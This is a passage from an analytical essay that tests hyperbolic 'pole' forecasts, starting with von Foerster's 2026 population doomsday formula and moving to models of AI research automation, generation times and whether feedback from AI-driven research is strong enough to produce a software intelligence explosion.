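Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years. The 0.87 of a year gives the day in the title, although the fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way.

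Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with nature and grows faster. Later writers made the mechanism more specific, arguing that more people produce more inventions, which in turn support more people. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years.

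A short calculation shows why this gives a hyperbola. Suppose that the number of people the world can feed is proportional to its technology. Suppose also that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and that each invention improves technology by the same percentage. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of people, and population grows at the same rate as technology:

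dN/dt = b·N²

where b is a constant. This is the growth equation with r = 2, so q = 1, almost exactly the fitted power of 0.99.

The table compares the years in which the formula reaches each billion with the United Nations' dates.

| World population | Year on the 1960 formula | Actual year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1964 | 1960 |
| 4 billion | 1980 | 1974 |
| 5 billion | 1989 | 1987 |
| 6 billion | 1996 | 1999 |
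| 7 billion | 2000 | 2011 |
| 8 billion | 2003 | 2022 |

Population was ahead of the forecast for about three decades. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up article was called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the pole. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* dates the escape from doomsday to around 2000.

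The slowdown was visible in the growth rate about 30 years before it was visible in the population level. Under the formula, the growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the years left until the pole date, so it should have risen from 1.6 per cent in 1965 to 2.7 per cent in 1990. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent and was lower by 1990.

Turchin explains the break by saying that humans cannot reproduce fast enough to follow the curve. This limit would have ended the accelerating growth eventually, but some countries' populations have grown by more than 3 per cent a year for long periods, so it was not the cause in the 1960s. A better explanation is that inventions stopped leading to more people. As families became richer and better educated, they had fewer children, and new technology raised incomes instead of population. Von Foerster and his colleagues had calculated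 that halting growth would require an average family of just over two children, and the world average has since fallen close to that.

Moving the pole later doesn't fix the forecast. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a hyperbola with a power of 1.17 and a pole around 2100 also fits population reasonably well by eye. But that curve implies growth of 1.6 per cent a year in 2026, nearly twice the actual rate.

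### Forecasts said to converge on 2030

Turchin argues that several independent hyperbolic forecasts point to about 2030. His table gives their original dates and his updates.

| Forecast | Original date | Updated date |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, 1960 | 2026 | None |
| Vinge, 1993 | 2005–2030 | 2030 |
| Panov and Diakonov, 1994 | 2004 | 2024 |
| Schmidhuber, 2006 | 2040 | 2036 |
| Mean | 2019–2025 | 2030 |

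The agreement comes mostly from averaging. The original dates span 36 years, and the three updated dates still span 12 years. By the end of 2026, von Foerster's date and the updated Panov date had both passed.

Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the term "singularity", said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not get this range from a fitted pole. The "updated" date of 2030 is the end of his original range.

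The physicist Alexander Panov based his forecast on a list of revolutions in history, in which each period is 2.67 times shorter than the one before. All the future periods then add up to 60 per cent of the latest one, so the pole always comes soon after the last event on the list, and adding a later event can move it. Panov estimated 2004, plus or minus 15 years. His last two events, in 1830 and 1950, are 120 years apart, which on their own would put the pole 72 years after 1950, around the end of 2021. Turchin added turning points in 1991 and 2012, which moved the pole to 2024. Adding the release of ChatGPT in 2022 as the next event moves it to 2028.

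The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used a similar list with different events, so his forecast has the same weakness. People also know more about recent history and tend to list more of its events, which makes the intervals between events shrink towards the present even if history isn't accelerating.

The population forecasts are not independent evidence either. The historian Andrey Korotayev explained the same population curve with a feedback between people and inventions, which adds a mechanism but no new data series. Later fits give different dates for the pole (2030, 2052 and 2078) even though they use the same population history.

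According to Turchin, Korotayev reviewed the forecasts in 2018 and found that they converge on 2027 to 2029, but concluded that this marks the end of past trends and the start of a global slowdown. The population data support Korotayev's reading, since growth slowed long before the pole. Turchin suggests counting computers along with people, because that total is still growing quickly. But changing the definition after a forecast fails makes the forecast very hard to test. Phones also don't invent anything, though an AI system that does research might, and the argument for a pole in AI is based on that possibility.

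### How AI could restore the feedback

For population, the feedback broke because inventions stopped producing more people. AI could bypass that step, because better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI researcher. Ord shows what this does to a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of human researchers and β above zero, the growth rate of A falls over time.

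If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A. Substituting C·A for L gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

With computing power held constant, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, which means that extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it.

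Growth is exponential only if λ and β are exactly equal. Economists call this a knife edge, because a small change in either direction leads to a different kind of growth. After ten doublings of A, the growth rate doubles if r = 1.1 and halves if r = 0.9.

Most long exponential trends don't depend on this balance, so they needn't be unlikely. If the number of researchers companies employ grows at a constant percentage rate, A settles into exponential growth at λ/β times that rate, for any β above zero. That growth would change only if AI took over enough of the research for its own progress to determine how much research labour there is.

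Double-exponential growth falls between exponential and hyperbolic growth and has no pole. In Ord's example, each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. He considers this plausible but says that duplicated work or harder problems could easily push growth out of this narrow range. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round of improvement takes.

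### Why each round has to get shorter

The equations above assume that an improvement starts helping research immediately, but developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and it largely determines whether a pole is possible.

| Generation time | Gain in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant percentage | Exponential growth |
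| Constant | Proportional to the square of the level | Double-exponential growth |
| Falls as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | Any finite amount | No pole |
| Halves every round | Constant amount | Pole |
| Falls to a minimum above zero | Constant percentage | Growth approaches a faster exponential |

In the third row, the generation time approaches zero so slowly that the times still add up to infinity, and only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. In the fourth row, the times add up to twice the first generation time, so infinitely many rounds fit into that period. Even a small constant gain per round then adds up to infinity.

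Ord illustrates this with a model that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI systems take over the work of designing faster chips, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the pole comes after four years. But however fast the systems worked, they would have to wait for factories to make the chips, so the doubling time could not keep halving.

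Ord thinks every route to better AI probably has a minimum generation time. Some improvements, such as changing the software around a model, take seconds, but on their own they would soon run out. Improving the main phase of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. He therefore expects progress to speed up as AI replaces human researchers, then continue at a faster but constant percentage rate, and eventually level off. While progress is speeding up, the data could easily look hyperbolic.

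Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times. These figures would be more useful for this question than another fit to the same curve, because doubling times can fall towards zero without a pole.

METR's time horizon could have a real pole, where it goes to infinity, if a model became perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests. Even then, the model might lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, which those tasks don't measure.

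### Whether the feedback is strong enough

#### The case for an explosion

The best-known argument that AI research could pass the threshold is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It assumes that AI can do all AI research and that the amount of hardware stays the same.

Forethought illustrates the argument with a simple model in which progress depends on the number of papers written. At the start, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double software efficiency. The same hardware can then run two researchers, who together write two papers a month. The pace after that depends on how many papers each further doubling needs.

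| Papers needed for successive doublings | Months per doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | Growth slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | Exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | Pole after 8 months |

Improvements get harder to find in all three cases. Growth accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before. Forethought measures the return to research as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This return corresponds to λ/β in Ord's equation and has to be above 1 for a pole.

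Forethought draws on estimates by Epoch AI from several fields. The central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning. Forethought raises its estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and some improvements made after training. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while its scenario holds hardware constant.

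The threshold of 1 is in the middle of that range on a log scale. If doubling research labour doubles its output, a return of 0.5 makes efficiency grow linearly, while a return of 2 gives a hyperbola with q = 2. The adjustments are also rough judgements, some as large as a factor of two. Forethought's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" is reasonable as a statement of uncertainty, but these numbers can't support a date.

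#### Bottlenecks

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, so a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments they can run. Forethought replies that better software lets each experiment use less computing power, and that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. Whether this is enough depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing attempt to measure that as inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, so the limit could matter a great deal.

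Training time is another obstacle. Forethought suggests that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a better model. If this continued, training times could approach zero. In Ord's analysis, a pole requires them to, so his doubts about very short generation times are a serious objection.

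Progress can also stall because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose that training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI reduces the computing for one of them to almost nothing. The total still falls by only about half, however good AI becomes at that step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows when the unimproved step accounts for most of the computing.

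#### An estimate of the current feedback

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities to measure the strength of the feedback:

- the return to research
- how much AI's abilities add to research effort
- how much better software adds to AI's abilities

If the product is above 1, progress can keep accelerating even if human labour and computing power don't grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Self-sustaining acceleration can end without a pole if any of the three quantities falls.

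The return to research equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of efficiency growth ranging from about threefold to tenfold a year. If research effort grows threefold a year, the return is between 1 and 2.1.

They then make a rough calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Based on reported productivity gains among engineers, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, but it would need to be about four times as productive. They conclude that the feedback is currently too weak but appears to be getting stronger.

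Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. The ratio of 9 to 15 suggests a strength of about 0.6. A 1 per cent improvement from outside the loop leads to a further 0.6 per cent, then 0.36 per cent and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. At a strength of 0.8, the total would be 5 per cent. An increase in strength from 0.6 to 0.8 could therefore double the rate of progress, although neither value is high enough for a pole. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic could likewise come from feedback well below the threshold.

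Cunningham and a co-author of the paper called the calibration "very loose" in a July note published by METR (2026), before the paper's September version, and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Companies' own accounts suggest that researchers are using AI much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that can write entire files. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Spending doesn't measure how many useful ideas researchers get from the agents, so it can't show whether the 9 per cent figure has risen.

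### The feedback behind each series

#### Papers

For papers, the feedback would be that AI-assisted research improves AI, which then leads to more research. Forethought's simple model assumes that every paper contributes the same amount, which isn't true of arXiv papers. A paper written quickly with AI's help adds one to the count even if nothing in it improves AI, in which case the feedback stops with that paper.

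More papers can even be a sign that progress is getting harder. In the first row of Forethought's table, each doubling of efficiency needs three times as many papers as the last, so the number of papers keeps rising while progress slows. AI companies could also use AI to make rapid progress but publish very little of it, so a real explosion might barely affect the arXiv counts.

#### Training compute

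Training compute has a more direct feedback, because better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within AI companies. For this feedback alone to produce a pole, revenue would have to grow more than in proportion to compute. If ten times as much compute brings in ten times the revenue, and companies reinvest a constant share at constant prices, growth is only exponential. Investors can speed up growth for a while by paying for chips before the revenue arrives, but they can't increase their contribution indefinitely.

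Training compute has grown steadily since 2020, with no sign that revenue is raising the growth rate. Each round of feedback from revenue to compute is also slow, because a large data centre takes about two years to build. According to Ord's analysis, this feedback cannot produce a pole unless construction times could shrink towards zero.

#### Searches

Publicity can increase searches. When more people look up AI, journalists write more about it, and their readers look it up too. This might produce exponential growth at first. But each new searcher has to come from the people who aren't yet interested, so the feedback weakens as the audience grows, which naturally produces a logistic curve.
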